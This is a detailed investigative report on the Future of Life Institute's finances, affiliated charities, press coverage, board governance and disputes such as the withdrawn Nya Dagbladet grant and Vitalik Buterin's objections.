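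In 2024 the foundation spent about $13 million on things other than its grant to FLI. If it spent the same in 2025 and its investments neither rose nor fell, it ended that year with about $116 million. FLI's own $4.3 million in net assets brings the total to about $120 million. The table shows how long this money would last from the end of 2025 if FLI kept spending $46.2 million a year, and how long it would last if some of the assumptions changed. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

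| Assumption | Money available | Spending per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation keeps spending $13 million a year on other things | 120 | 59 | 2.0 |
| The foundation spends money only on FLI from 2025 on | 134 | 46 | 2.9 |
| As in the first row, but FLI's grants fall back to their 2024 level | 120 | 40 | 3.0 |
| As in the first row, but the $180.9 million missing from the 2022 grant lists is intact and available | 301 | 59 | 5.1 |

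Investment returns of 7 percent a year from the end of 2025 would add only about two months to the first estimate, because the money would leave too quickly to earn much.

FLF's current balance is unclear, but it had $25.0 million at the end of 2022, according to Cause IQ. FLI and the Lightcone Foundation have also put at least $30 million into the Silicon Valley Community Foundation since 2021, and some of that may still be in donor-advised funds. The largest unknown is the $180.9 million that FLI probably sent abroad in 2022. FLI may have no access to that money, or its directors may control all of it. If the unexplained $78.7 million on Imperigo's directory page were the Lightcone Foundation's balance at the end of 2024, the money would last only a few months into 2026.

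On the best available evidence, the known money would last two or three years at the 2025 rate, which is hard to reconcile with the "long-term stability" FLI describes on its finances page. Universities commonly spend 4 or 5 percent of an endowment each year, while the foundation's 2025 grants to FLI were about 26 percent of its probable balance at the start of the year.

Spending so fast could still be the right choice if FLI expects the most important decisions about AI to come within a few years, because it would then have little reason to save money for the 2040s. But in that case it is spending the gift down, and potential donors should know that it may need new money soon.

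### Accounts for the whole group

Consolidated accounts would treat all the organizations in the group as one and remove the payments between them. For example, in 2024 FLI's expenses were $17.4 million and the Lightcone Foundation's were $34.1 million, for a total of $51.5 million. But that total includes the foundation's $21.05 million grant to FLI. Without that grant, their combined expenses were about $30.5 million.

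FLI does not appear to have consolidated audited accounts. According to Civic Intelligence, FLI told the IRS that it was not included in any for 2024, and the Lightcone Foundation said the same of itself for 2022. The foundation had a separate audit. FLI's 2025 accounts also cover only FLI.

The absence of combined accounts is not evidence of a breach. American accounting rules generally require one charity to consolidate another's accounts with its own when it both has an economic interest in the other charity and can appoint most of that charity's board. Having the same people on both boards does not by itself meet that test. Related charities can still publish combined accounts voluntarily.

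On FLI's returns, grants to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark leads, appear to stop after 2023. But Kindora lists two grants to it from the Lightcone Foundation that readers of FLI's returns alone would miss. They total $8.0 million, about as much as FLI itself gave it from 2021 to 2023. The Lightcone Foundation also gave $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation and $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation, both of which Tegmark leads. Together, the three charities received $9.9 million, or 22 percent of the Lightcone Foundation's listed grants for 2023 and 2024.

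The same list contains no grant to FLF, the charity that the Lightcone Foundation exists to support. Given the grants listed, any unlisted grant to FLF in 2024 could only have been very small, so the foundation is a less likely source of FLF's later funding than its stated purpose suggests.

Anyone who wants complete financial information could ask for the Lightcone Foundation's audited accounts. In its return for 2022, the foundation offered the public its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy on request. It didn't mention its financial statements, although the form has a question about those too.

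### What the lobbying registers add

Germany's register of parliamentary lobbyists gives clearer information about who funds FLI than FLI's own finances page does. American law lets FLI, a Pennsylvania public charity, keep its donors' names private, but its German entry must name anyone who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of its total donations.

The auditors signed the 2025 accounts on June 16, 2026, and FLI's Lobbyregister entry linked to them two weeks later. With an extension, FLI could have waited until November to file its American return for the same year. The Lobbyregister entry lists the Lightcone Foundation as the source of about €38.5 million, which it describes as an unrestricted donation.

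In July 2023, FLI declined to provide its accounts for 2022, the year of the large transfers, because the audit was not finished, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). It referred readers to its finances page and the EU Transparency Register instead. FLI later filed statements that cover 2022, but they do not break down the grants.

The related-party notes are the most useful part of the 2025 accounts because they name the Lightcone Foundation as connected to FLI. The 2024 file has bookmarks for an auditor's report and notes, but its searchable text includes neither, though they may be in the file as images. A search of the 2024 file for "Lightcone" finds nothing.

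FLI should also check the German entry more carefully. In June 2026 the entry still listed Aguirre as treasurer and misspelled Campbell, the California city where FLI has its address. FLI gave its lobbying costs for 2025 as zero, down from between €40,000 and €50,000 in 2024. Yet it still named three lobbyists and listed a treaty on autonomous weapons that it wants Germany to pursue. FLI may have done no lobbying in Germany in 2025, or someone may have left the figure blank.

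FLI's current finances page also links to its entry in the EU Transparency Register for details of its funding. Under the register's rules, nonprofits must name any contributor that supplies more than 10 percent of their budget and over €10,000, so the Lightcone Foundation should appear there too. Readers can therefore find the foundation's name through FLI's own links, but presumably most visitors will not follow them.

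### Do donors influence FLI's positions?

On its current finances page, FLI describes Tallinn's role as a director and then states that "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions." Most readers will take this to mean that outside donors can't buy influence over FLI's policies, and the accounts give that claim some support. No outside donor could have had much financial leverage in 2024 or 2025, when outside donations totaled $123,441. One person's $600,000 gift in 2023 equaled less than 4 percent of that year's spending. Buterin can't threaten to withhold his gift, because it was unconditional and was completed long ago.

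Taken literally, though, the statement is wrong. The Lightcone Foundation was FLI's largest donor in 2025 and the source of 99 percent of its revenue, and FLI itself calls the money a donation in the German register. The statement is true only if "donor" excludes the foundation. The two boards share directors, so some of the people who make sure that FLI's positions fit its mission also help decide how much money it receives.

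FLI's accounts also would not identify an outsider who gave to FLI through the Lightcone Foundation. They would name only the foundation, which would not have to publish the donor's name. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the $9.7 million in revenue that Kindora lists could all be investment income. The foundation's tax returns would at least separate gifts from investment income.

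FLI does not say how much Tallinn has given or when, only that he "has donated to FLI in the past". His vote on the board gives him influence whatever the amount, but without the figures, nobody outside FLI can tell whether he is also a major funder.

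## Press reports and opponents' research on the finances

In March 2024, nearly three years after Buterin's gift, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". The sum and the donor's name were already public, but in different documents. FLI's 2021 tax return, due by November 2022 at the latest, listed the sum without the name, and the annual report it published in October 2023 named Buterin. Bordelon's article reported both to readers who follow Congress, where FLI lobbies for more federal spending on AI safety research.

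InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* cites the Politico article for the size of the gift and for a complaint about FLI's policies. FLI wanted limits on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Critics said this would protect the technology giants by making it harder for start-ups to compete. The size of the gift affects how long FLI can keep making its case, but it isn't evidence for either side. The article's web address includes the phrase "crypto war chest". By March 2024 that was no longer accurate unless one counted the Lightcone Foundation's money as well as FLI's own.

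Candid, an organization that collects data on charities, carried the news under the headline "Future of Life Institute Received $665 Million in Crypto". The figure matches the value FLI recorded, but many readers would take it as the amount FLI had to spend.

### CoinDesk's story and its copies

CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, covered FLI's finances in March 2026, after Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute. Readers can check Politico's main figure against a tax return, but CoinDesk was mostly reporting a post by Buterin on X. MEXC's copy of the article, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), gives two figures that appear in no tax return. One is the amount Buterin expected FLI to cash out, for which he is the only source. The other is the roughly $500 million that FLI raised, which is consistent with the returns. FLI did not immediately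 reply to CoinDesk, so the article gives only the donor's side.

The headline has a third number, a "$1 billion AI policy war chest". No measure of FLI's money comes close to that, including the booked value of Buterin's gift. The $1 billion may be a paper value for everything he gave away, including the tokens for the Indian relief fund.

The story changed as others retold it. BlockEden.xyz (2026), the blog of a company that sells blockchain services, called CoinDesk's article an "investigation" and wrote that FLI had redirected the money "toward aggressive political lobbying". Lobbying fees made up 1.6 percent of FLI's spending in 2024. That figure covers only outside lobbyists. FLI also employs policy staff and pays other groups to do advocacy, so its full political spending is higher. But lobbying can't have used up anywhere near $500 million. Investment losses, grants to affiliates and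 the untraced $180.9 million account for most of the money.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, wrongly lists a grant of $665.8 million to FLI. The model marked the entry "confirmed" with 95 percent confidence because Wikipedia gave the same figure, but Wikipedia was reporting FLI's endowment in 2021, not a grant. The entry also dates the sale of about $500 million in tokens to March 2026, the month of CoinDesk's article. FLI could not have sold them then, since it held only $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022 and, according to its 2024 accounts, $31,395 at the end of 2024.

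### Paying for online videos

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on FLI's funding of people who make online content about AI risk, which the tax returns barely show. FLI started a "digital media accelerator" in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to Ben Cumming of FLI. The application form gives planned spending of $100,000 a month.

At that rate the program would cost $1.2 million a year, about 3 percent of what FLI spent in 2025. This is the planned amount, and FLI may have spent more or less. Its Form 990 would not settle how much it spent, because charities don't have to name the individuals they give grants to, and FLI could also record the payments as contracts or marketing. Reporters can learn more about the payments by asking the creators directly than by reading the accounts.

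FLI's opponents pay for videos too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Taylor Lorenz's reporting in Wired that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the message of Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group. Leading the Future, the political fund that runs the group, raised $125 million in 2025, 2.7 times what FLI spent that year on all its work.

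### The InfluenceWatch profile

InfluenceWatch belongs to the Capital Research Center, a conservative organization that studies and often criticizes progressive charities and their donors. Its profile of FLI is fairly restrained, and most of its financial figures come from tax returns. However, it lists a gift of $665.8 million in 2021 but total revenue of only $549.5 million for the same year, and leaves the difference unexplained.

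Both numbers are right, apart from a slip in rounding. Form 990 deducts losses on the sale of assets from revenue, so in millions of dollars FLI's revenue was

670.5 in gifts + 2.6 in dividends and interest − 123.6 in losses = 549.5.

The profile's sources date from May 2024, but its latest balance is for the end of 2021, before FLI moved most of its money. That balance was 46 times FLI's wealth a year later.

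InfluenceWatch also writes that most of Buterin's donation "was converted to endowment", without mentioning the Lightcone Foundation or FLF. This confuses FLI with its affiliates, and "most" is doubtful because FLI's 2022 grants to the two affiliates came to only 28 percent of the gift's booked value. "Most" could be true only if a large part of the untraced $180.9 million also went into long-term savings.

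InfluenceWatch names the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge, which it describes as an effective altruism group, among FLI's funders. The community foundation sponsors donor-advised funds, so its name does not show who chose to support FLI. It has also received millions from FLI, which a list of funders does not show.

### The billion-dollar total

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has long criticized the AI safety movement.

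The billion depends heavily on FLI. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt took two existing estimates of funding for work on existential risk from AI, $500 million and $883 million, and added FLI's $665 million to each. She gave the results as about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. (The first sum actually comes to nearly $1.2 billion.)

The addition uses the booked value, which FLI could never have raised by selling. With the probable proceeds of $400 million to $550 million instead, the higher total still reaches $1 billion, but the lower one is between $900 million and $1.05 billion and may not.

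A bigger problem is that Sacks uses the total as if money a charity received were money it had spent on persuading the public. From 2021 to 2024 FLI spent about $45 million, excluding identified grants to its affiliates and the untraced $180.9 million. The $45 million includes technical research and office costs as well as advocacy. Weiss-Blatt was right to include Buterin's gift in a list of the field's funding, and leaving it out would have been a worse mistake than overvaluing it. But the total doesn't show how much anyone spent to make people distrust AI.

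Her work on individual grants is more useful. In an article listed in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, Weiss-Blatt objects to a film that places Tristan Harris midway between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up. She points out that Harris's Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from FLI, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The grant is not among the direct grants identified for 2022 and 2023, so FLI either made it in another year or paid it through a donor-advised fund. The grant doesn't prove that FLI shaped Harris's views, but viewers of the film might well want to know about it.

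### The Bull Moose Project

The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of donors and people connected to the AI company Anthropic who channel money into left-leaning causes. It calls FLI one of several "front groups" that disguise the donors' aims. The New York Post reported the findings in 2026.

According to Pixel Envy, the group shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining who funds it. Contributors to Build American AI's parent fund include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic has spent money on the other side, including $20 million for a rival political group.

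The report's figures differ between its summary, the press release by Bull Moose Project president Aiden Buzzetti (*Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*), and the Post's article as Pixel Envy quotes it.

| | Summary | Press release | New York Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already out | $5.9 billion "deployed" | $6 billion spent supporting Democrats and left-wing causes | $5.9 billion spent |
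| Money to come | $37.8 billion publicly committed | $40 billion pledged by Anthropic's founders | $37.8 billion pledged |
| The $611 million | Political giving | Not mentioned | Gifts to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organizations |
| The 99.8 percent for Democrats | Share of the $611 million | Share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees | Share of candidates |

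About 87 percent of the $43 billion in the title is money that people have promised to give away, largely from shares they have yet to sell. The value of these pledges will change with the share price, much as the value of Buterin's tokens did, and the founders could give the money to causes unrelated to AI. Not all of the money already given is for AI either. Two-thirds of it is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaking organization, which also funds global health and farm animal welfare.

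The summary gives no figure for FLI, but FLI's own records give an upper limit. Excluding Buterin and the Lightcone Foundation, donors gave FLI about $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020, $4.6 million in 2021 and less than $0.8 million from 2022 to 2025. Even if all of that came from the network the report describes, the total would be under $19 million, or about 0.3 percent of the $5.9 billion. Moskovitz's organization, then called Open Philanthropy, helped pay for FLI's early research grants. In 2022, FLI made a grant to Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Past grants don't refute that, but they explain why opponents link FLI to the movement.

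Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry accuse the safety movement of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Tallinn as an early Anthropic investor and says he did not respond to the paper. Neither FLI's ban on donations from AI companies nor the Form 990 test of independence covers a director's investments.

If Tallinn still holds a stake in Anthropic, FLI's conflict-of-interest policy would seem to require him to tell the board before it considers a proposal that would help Anthropic against its rivals. Much of FLI's campaigning would hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals, because it opposes the race to build superintelligence, in which Anthropic takes part. But FLI's tax returns would not show a board member's financial interest of this kind, so a short public statement on how FLI handles it would help.

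### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand records from nonprofits that had criticized it. FLI was one of at least seven that disclosed receiving a subpoena, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Many of the demands concerned whether Musk had funded or been involved with the organization.

The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, defended the subpoenas as part of preserving evidence for the Musk case. Kwon singled out Encode, a youth advocacy group that had sided with Musk, and said the purpose was to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. But the founder of The Midas Project, another recipient, said its subpoena also demanded its communications with journalists and lawmakers. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed those communications to find out who was paying its critics.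 Some OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company's tactics.

The suspicion about Musk had some basis in FLI's case, since he paid for its first grant program in 2015. The accounts for 2024 and 2025 show outside donations too small for him to have been a significant direct donor in those years. FLI has not said who gave it $600,000 in 2023.

A company can use a subpoena to get information that these accounts don't contain, such as the donors' names that FLI reports privately to the tax authority. A similar subpoena to the Lightcone Foundation could show whether an outsider had given money through it. These records usually stay with the parties unless someone files them in court, so the public may never see them.

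### Disclosures after the coverage

FLI has published more about its finances since 2024, but the dates are only weak evidence that press coverage was the reason. FLI adopted its conflict-of-interest policy a month before Politico's article. In April 2024, a few weeks after the article, it published a web page on its $3.25 million grant to the Improve the News Foundation. That page may have been a response to press attention, but it could equally have been an ordinary website update.

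The Future of Life Institute (FLI) rewrote its finances page after CoinDesk's story, adding links to its tax return and its EU register entry. FLI would have needed to update the page for the new year anyway, and the new page uses figures from accounts that the auditors signed in June 2026, three months after the story. The clearest disclosure is in the German lobbying register, where the Lightcone Foundation's name appears because of German rules on large donors.

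On its FAQ page, FLI now describes FLF as an affiliate, but it mentions neither its founding grant to FLF nor the Lightcone Foundation.

Opponents have put little pressure on FLI over these matters. The InfluenceWatch profile and the Bull Moose Project's summary both omit the $8.3 million FLI gave to a charity led by its own president, and the salaries its founders began to draw after the gift. Both were in public tax returns, and either would have made a stronger criticism than the claim that FLI is part of a $43 billion machine.

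## Two disputes that tested the leadership

Two public disputes provide some evidence of how FLI's directors behave when someone challenges a decision, a subject its tax returns and audited accounts contain little about. In 2022, FLI offered and then withdrew a $100,000 grant to a foundation tied to a far-right Swedish news site. In 2026, Buterin publicly objected to how FLI was using its money.

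### The offer to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation

Nya Dagbladet is a Swedish online newspaper. Expo, a Swedish organization that investigates far-right groups, reported that the paper publishes Holocaust revisionism and promotes "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. In 2022 Nya Dagbladet's senior editors set up a foundation to promote independent journalism, and the foundation asked FLI to fund a media project.

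FLI told the foundation in August that it intended to make the grant. The foundation asked for a letter confirming this, and Tegmark signed one as president, dated September 7. The letter said that FLI "has approved a grant" of $100,000 and would pay once the foundation was registered in Sweden. The county authorities registered it on October 20. In November FLI told the foundation that it would not get the grant, and FLI never paid it anything.

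The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) sets out the seven steps of its grant process. FLI receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to fund the proposal and tells the applicant. It investigates the applicant further only after this, and then sends a contract and pays. The Swedish proposal failed at the fifth step, the further investigation, when FLI found that the newspaper endorsed ethnopluralism. FLI described the letter as a nonbinding statement of intent. It concluded that its early vetting had been insufficient but that its due diligence had worked.

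The letter's wording doesn't fit this account well. It gave registration as the only remaining condition, so an applicant could reasonably have read it as a final decision. The dates fit the account better. If registration had been the last condition, FLI should have paid soon after October 20, but it turned the foundation down in November, weeks before Expo first asked about the grant on December 15. FLI could prove this by publishing the rejection letter, as some commenters on the EA Forum requested.

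Some commenters also suspected that FLI had written the letter to help the foundation register. If so, the letter didn't work, because county officials told the foundation that they could not take into account money it had yet to receive.

The order of the steps was itself a problem, because FLI made its most careful check after telling the applicant to expect money. It could then act on a bad result only by going back on its word. FLI did not overlook the warning sign it found, though a grantmaker under deadline pressure, or one whose president had signed the letter, might be tempted to do so at that stage.

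### Who approved it and what the board knew

FLI has not said who first supported the proposal. According to Expo, Tegmark was one of three members of the grants team, so he helped run the process and also signed its result.

Expo first contacted Tegmark on December 15, the day his mother died. He replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". This was true in the sense that FLI had already rejected the proposal and had never signed a contract, but it is hard to reconcile with a letter that says FLI had approved a grant. He stopped answering after Expo showed him the letter.

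Expo then wrote to FLI's board and grants team. Aguirre replied on December 18 that FLI had not paid the foundation and did not plan to, and added, "Please direct any further questions to Max." On December 23, the law firm Dentons wrote to Expo on FLI's behalf. It said "FLI and its Board" had decided before Expo's first inquiry not to fund the foundation.

If the lawyers were right, the board knew about the proposal by mid-December. No public document shows when any director other than Tegmark first heard of it, or whether the board voted on the offer or the rejection. In its January statement, FLI attributed the final decisions to its "leadership", which could mean the board, its officers or the grants team.

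The board may well have had no part in the original offer. That would not be a failing, because the sum was less than 0.03 percent of the grants FLI made in 2022, and boards commonly leave decisions of that size to staff. Aguirre's reply is more revealing, because a reporter had asked the board about a letter the president had signed, and Aguirre, another director, sent the questions back to the president.

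FLI later explained that its president, Tegmark, was dealing with his mother's death, its treasurer, Chita-Tegmark, was on maternity leave, and its secretary, Aguirre, was on a two-week trip abroad. These are good reasons for a slow reply, but they also show how few people could speak for the organization. The three held all of the board's offices. Tallinn and Krakovna were also directors, but Expo's article mentions no reply from either. An independent chair would have been the obvious person to answer questions about the president.

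### The president's brother

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet over several years. The paper's site also carried episodes of his podcast, on which Tegmark had been a guest. Expo reported this as the only connection it could find between Tegmark and the newspaper, and did not claim that it explained the offer.

FLI denied nepotism. It said that Shapiro wrote for the paper without pay, that the proposal asked for no money for him, and that his podcast carried no advertising, so the paper's links to it earned him nothing. Tegmark told VICE World News that the grant "would not have funded my brother", and that Shapiro was shocked by the revelations and planned to have nothing more to do with the paper. Nobody has produced evidence against these statements.

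However, these answers are mostly about money. A relative's involvement can also lead a funder to treat an applicant more favorably, even if the relative gains nothing. FLI did not say whether Shapiro had introduced the two organizations, or whether Tegmark had told the other directors that his brother wrote for the paper. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had played any part in the contacts between the two organizations.

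A brother who writes for the applicant's newspaper would probably count as a potential conflict under the conflict-of-interest policy FLI adopted in 2024. In a similar case today, Tegmark would have to tell the board about the relationship and leave the room while the other members decided whether the conflict was real.

### What commenters asked and what FLI changed

Expo published its article on January 13, 2023. Tegmark then posted a statement on the EA Forum in which FLI confirmed the rejection but attacked Expo's headline for mentioning Musk, who had no role in the grant. FLI also noted that the Swedish government had given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021, and said it "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. Swedish commenters replied that the country's press subsidies are politically neutral, so the money was not an endorsement. On January 16 Tegmark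 added an explicit condemnation of Nazi groups, and two days later FLI published its full statement, expressing deep regret.

In the forum thread *[Linkpost] FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation* (2023), one commenter asked why FLI had chosen this newspaper over a more reputable one, how much it had known about the paper's politics, and whether it normally sent approval letters before doing due diligence. Another asked whether Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had recused themselves if Tegmark's brother was involved. A third argued that a married couple should not hold two of the five board seats at a charity that asks the public for money.

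FLI's full statement addressed most of the questions about process. FLI said it had taken Nya Dagbladet for a right-of-center paper critical of the establishment, and had valued its opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. It said the paper played down its extremism, and that FLI had not taken labels such as "far right" at face value because people now use them so loosely. FLI also said it usually told applicants of its intentions by informal email, and had written a letter this time because the applicant asked for one. The statement did not address recusal or the couple's seats on the board.

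A commenter who used to do due diligence professionally checked how hard it would have been to discover the paper's politics. English Wikipedia had no article on it in 2022, but Swedish Wikipedia already linked the paper to a far-right party and used the word "ethnopluralist". A few minutes of searching should have raised doubts, especially for Tegmark, who grew up in Sweden. This points to careless vetting rather than sympathy for the paper's views. Several commenters who had assumed the worst later apologized, and one early critic who had written at length concluded that ignorance was the right explanation.

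FLI promised more internal review of grants and, in some cases, outside review. Before taking a proposal further, it would look into the staff and history of any organization it did not already know well. This is a sensible fix because it moves much of the checking to before FLI promises a grant. But the announced changes all concern vetting applicants, and none gave the board a larger role or dealt with directors' conflicts of interest. FLI adopted its conflict-of-interest policy 13 months later and has not publicly linked it to this episode.

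A single case can't establish how good FLI's grantmaking usually is. FLI received scores of applications in 2022, and this one became well known because it went wrong. It would help to know how many offers FLI has withdrawn at the fifth step. If it withdraws a few every year, the step is a working safeguard, but if this is the only one, the step may normally be a formality that happened to catch an unusually bad applicant.

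The case also became public almost by accident, after the foundation sent Tegmark's letter to a Swedish county office and Expo obtained it through a public records request. The offer would not have appeared in FLI's tax returns because FLI paid nothing, and the returns would not have named a foreign recipient even if it had.

### Buterin's objections

VICE asked Buterin to comment on the Swedish offer, but he did not reply. (Its article put his 2021 gift at $25 million, the size of the grant program FLI announced that year.) Three years later, he publicly criticized FLI's strategy.

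Buterin explained his position in a post on X on March 13, 2026. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he wrote that he had expected the Shiba Inu bubble to burst quickly. He hurried to exchange some of the tokens for ether, Ethereum's currency, and split the rest between the Indian relief fund and FLI. He assumed that FLI would be able to cash out $10 million to $25 million, but by his account it raised about $500 million.

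His estimate was less than 4 percent of the value at which FLI booked the gift. He made it from memory five years later, but others had similar doubts at the time. Fortune (2021) quoted Kris Marszalek, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, on the 50 trillion tokens that Buterin gave to the relief fund. Marszalek warned that the market was too thin to absorb them and that the fund would probably receive much less than their paper value of about $1 billion, though he did not estimate how much.

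Buterin's main complaint was that FLI had changed course. In passages quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, he recalls that FLI showed him "a comprehensive roadmap" for reducing the major existential risks, including those from biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI. The plan also included promoting peace and helping people find the truth when others try to mislead them. He wrote that FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigning.

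He worries that large, well-funded political campaigns can provoke a backlash or solve a problem in an authoritarian and fragile way. He gives the example of biosafety, where FLI's main approach, as he describes it, is to build guards into AI models and machines that make genetic material so that they refuse dangerous requests. But people can get around these guards, for instance by retraining a model. A government that relied on them might next ban open-source AI, and then help one "good-guy AI company" to dominate the world. He wrote that approaches like this "make the rest of the world your enemy".

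Buterin still agreed with FLI about much of the problem. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports, as a "very good philosophical path forward". The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge and warns against AI concentrating power in a few hands. He and FLI disagree mainly about what to do. Buterin prefers technology that helps people defend themselves, and pointed to about $40 million he had recently put toward secure hardware and related research.

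Neither side appears to have published the roadmap, so outsiders can't compare it with what FLI did. But FLI's descriptions of itself have changed in the way Buterin describes. In January 2023 it named nuclear war and advanced AI as its particular concerns. FLI now describes its core mission on its FAQ page as "to advocate for a human future" and does not mention nuclear war there. Its marketing costs rose nearly sixfold between 2023 and 2025.

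Still, the change is one of emphasis. FLI was already campaigning before the gift, as with *Slaughterbots* in 2017, so a donor who looked into it in 2021 would have found plenty of advocacy. It was also still funding research in 2024, including work on the consequences of nuclear war.

### FLI's side

FLI does not appear to have published a direct reply to the post. Buterin is the main source for its reasons for the change. According to CryptoPotato, he wrote that FLI argued that AI had altered the situation since 2021 and that someone needed to counter large AI companies' spending on lobbying.

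This argument is serious because the industry-backed fund Leading the Future raised far more in 2025 than FLI spent. FLI also received the gift before the release of ChatGPT, and directors who kept to a 2021 plan regardless of what happened afterward would be doing their job badly.

FLI maintains that the gift was unconditional and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. This explains why FLI doesn't have to follow his advice, but it doesn't address his argument that FLI's campaigns could backfire.

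### What an unconditional gift gives up

When a donor attaches no conditions to a gift, the charity owns the money outright and has no agreement to break. The roadmap helped persuade Buterin to give, but unless he and FLI made it a term of the gift, it was only a statement of FLI's plans. He might have a legal claim if FLI had deliberately deceived him to get the tokens, but his complaint is that FLI's strategy is unwise, and a donor can't sue over that.

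A state attorney general could act if FLI spent the money outside its charitable purposes, but campaigning for AI regulation clearly falls within them.

Buterin could have kept some control by setting terms in advance, such as requiring FLI to return anything above $25 million or spend it on biological and nuclear risks. He would have needed to word the agreement carefully, because American courts have traditionally let attorneys general, not donors, enforce the terms of charitable gifts, although some states now give donors more power to sue. He also had little time to negotiate, since he thought the tokens could collapse at any moment, and little apparent reason to do so for a gift he expected to yield $25 million at most.

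FLI seems to have been more careful when it became a donor itself, since it probably attached conditions to the money it gave the Lightcone Foundation in 2022.

The lack of conditions also supports FLI's claim to be independent of its donors. Buterin, its largest outside donor, publicly criticized its strategy, and FLI could continue its work without losing any money. If he had instead promised $25 million a year for 20 years, he could have stopped paying in 2026, and FLI would have had to choose between its campaigns and most of its income. Many charities face this kind of pressure from a major donor and quietly adjust their work.

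People who support FLI's campaigns will see this as a strength, and they have a point. A donor can be wrong, and Buterin isn't a neutral judge, since he funds a competing approach to the same risks. But under this arrangement, FLI's directors alone decide whether he is right. Although he supplied nearly all of the organization's wealth, he could object only by posting on X, and smaller donors have even less influence.

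### No public dissent

No director appears to have publicly disagreed with the board over either dispute, and all five were still on the board in September 2026. Tallinn and Krakovna, the two directors who almost certainly count as independent, do not appear to have commented publicly on either dispute.

Their silence is weak evidence that they agreed, since directors often argue in private and then publicly support the result. Someone at FLI was willing to cancel a grant after the president had put his name to it, though that person may have been Tegmark himself. If the board discussed the Swedish grant in November 2022, its minutes should record who attended, whether Tegmark mentioned his brother, and whether any of the other four had already objected.

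## How the structure compares with legal rules and good-practice standards

The law allows a married couple to sit on the same charity board and affiliated charities to transfer money to one another. The legal rules that apply to FLI mostly concern how directors make decisions and what insiders receive. Voluntary standards are much stricter about who should be on the board.

### Legal tests

| Rule | Source | Result |
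|---|---|---|
| Insiders may not receive more than their work or property is worth | Internal Revenue Code, section 4958 | No public evidence of a breach |
| A supporting organization may not pay its major donors | Internal Revenue Code, section 4958 | The Lightcone Foundation reported no such payments for 2022, but its later grants to FLI raise a technical question |
| The same people must control a Type II supporting organization and the charity it supports | Internal Revenue Code, section 509(a)(3) | The Lightcone Foundation met this in 2022, by its own account |
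| Lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's work | Internal Revenue Code, sections 501(c)(3) and 501(h) | FLI's lobbying fees were well within the limits in 2024 |
| Directors must act with care, in good faith and in the charity's interests | Pennsylvania, California and Nevada law | No public evidence of a breach |
| No more than 49 percent of directors may be paid staff or contractors, or their relatives | California Corporations Code, section 5227 | Does not bind FLI; FLF's result depends on its board and pay since 2023 |

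The first rule works through taxes on the insider. Suppose a charity pays its president $450,000 for work worth $400,000. The president owes a tax of 25 percent of the $50,000 excess, or $12,500, and must repay the excess with interest. A president who fails to repay in time owes a second tax of 200 percent of the excess, or $100,000. Directors who knowingly approved the payment can also owe a smaller tax.

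A board can shift the burden of proof on whether pay is reasonable to the IRS if people without a conflict approve the pay in advance, rely on data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time. The pay clause of the Future of Life Institute's 2024 policy includes these steps, so the IRS would have difficulty challenging Aguirre's salary if the board followed them. The same protection covers Tegmark's pay from a related organization only if that organization's board also took these steps.

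The test compares pay with the value of the work, so it depends partly on hours worked. Based on the estimated hours FLI reported for 2024, Tegmark earned around $500 an hour, more than twice Aguirre's rate. A well-known MIT professor might be able to charge that as a consultant, but the comparison data the board used would be worth publishing.

Supporting organizations face a stricter rule. If one pays a substantial contributor, the law treats the whole payment as an excess benefit, however fair it was. A substantial contributor is, broadly, anyone who has given more than $5,000 and more than 2 percent of the organization's total contributions. Tallinn takes no salary from FLI, but if his past gifts to it passed that threshold, FLI could not pay him even an ordinary one.

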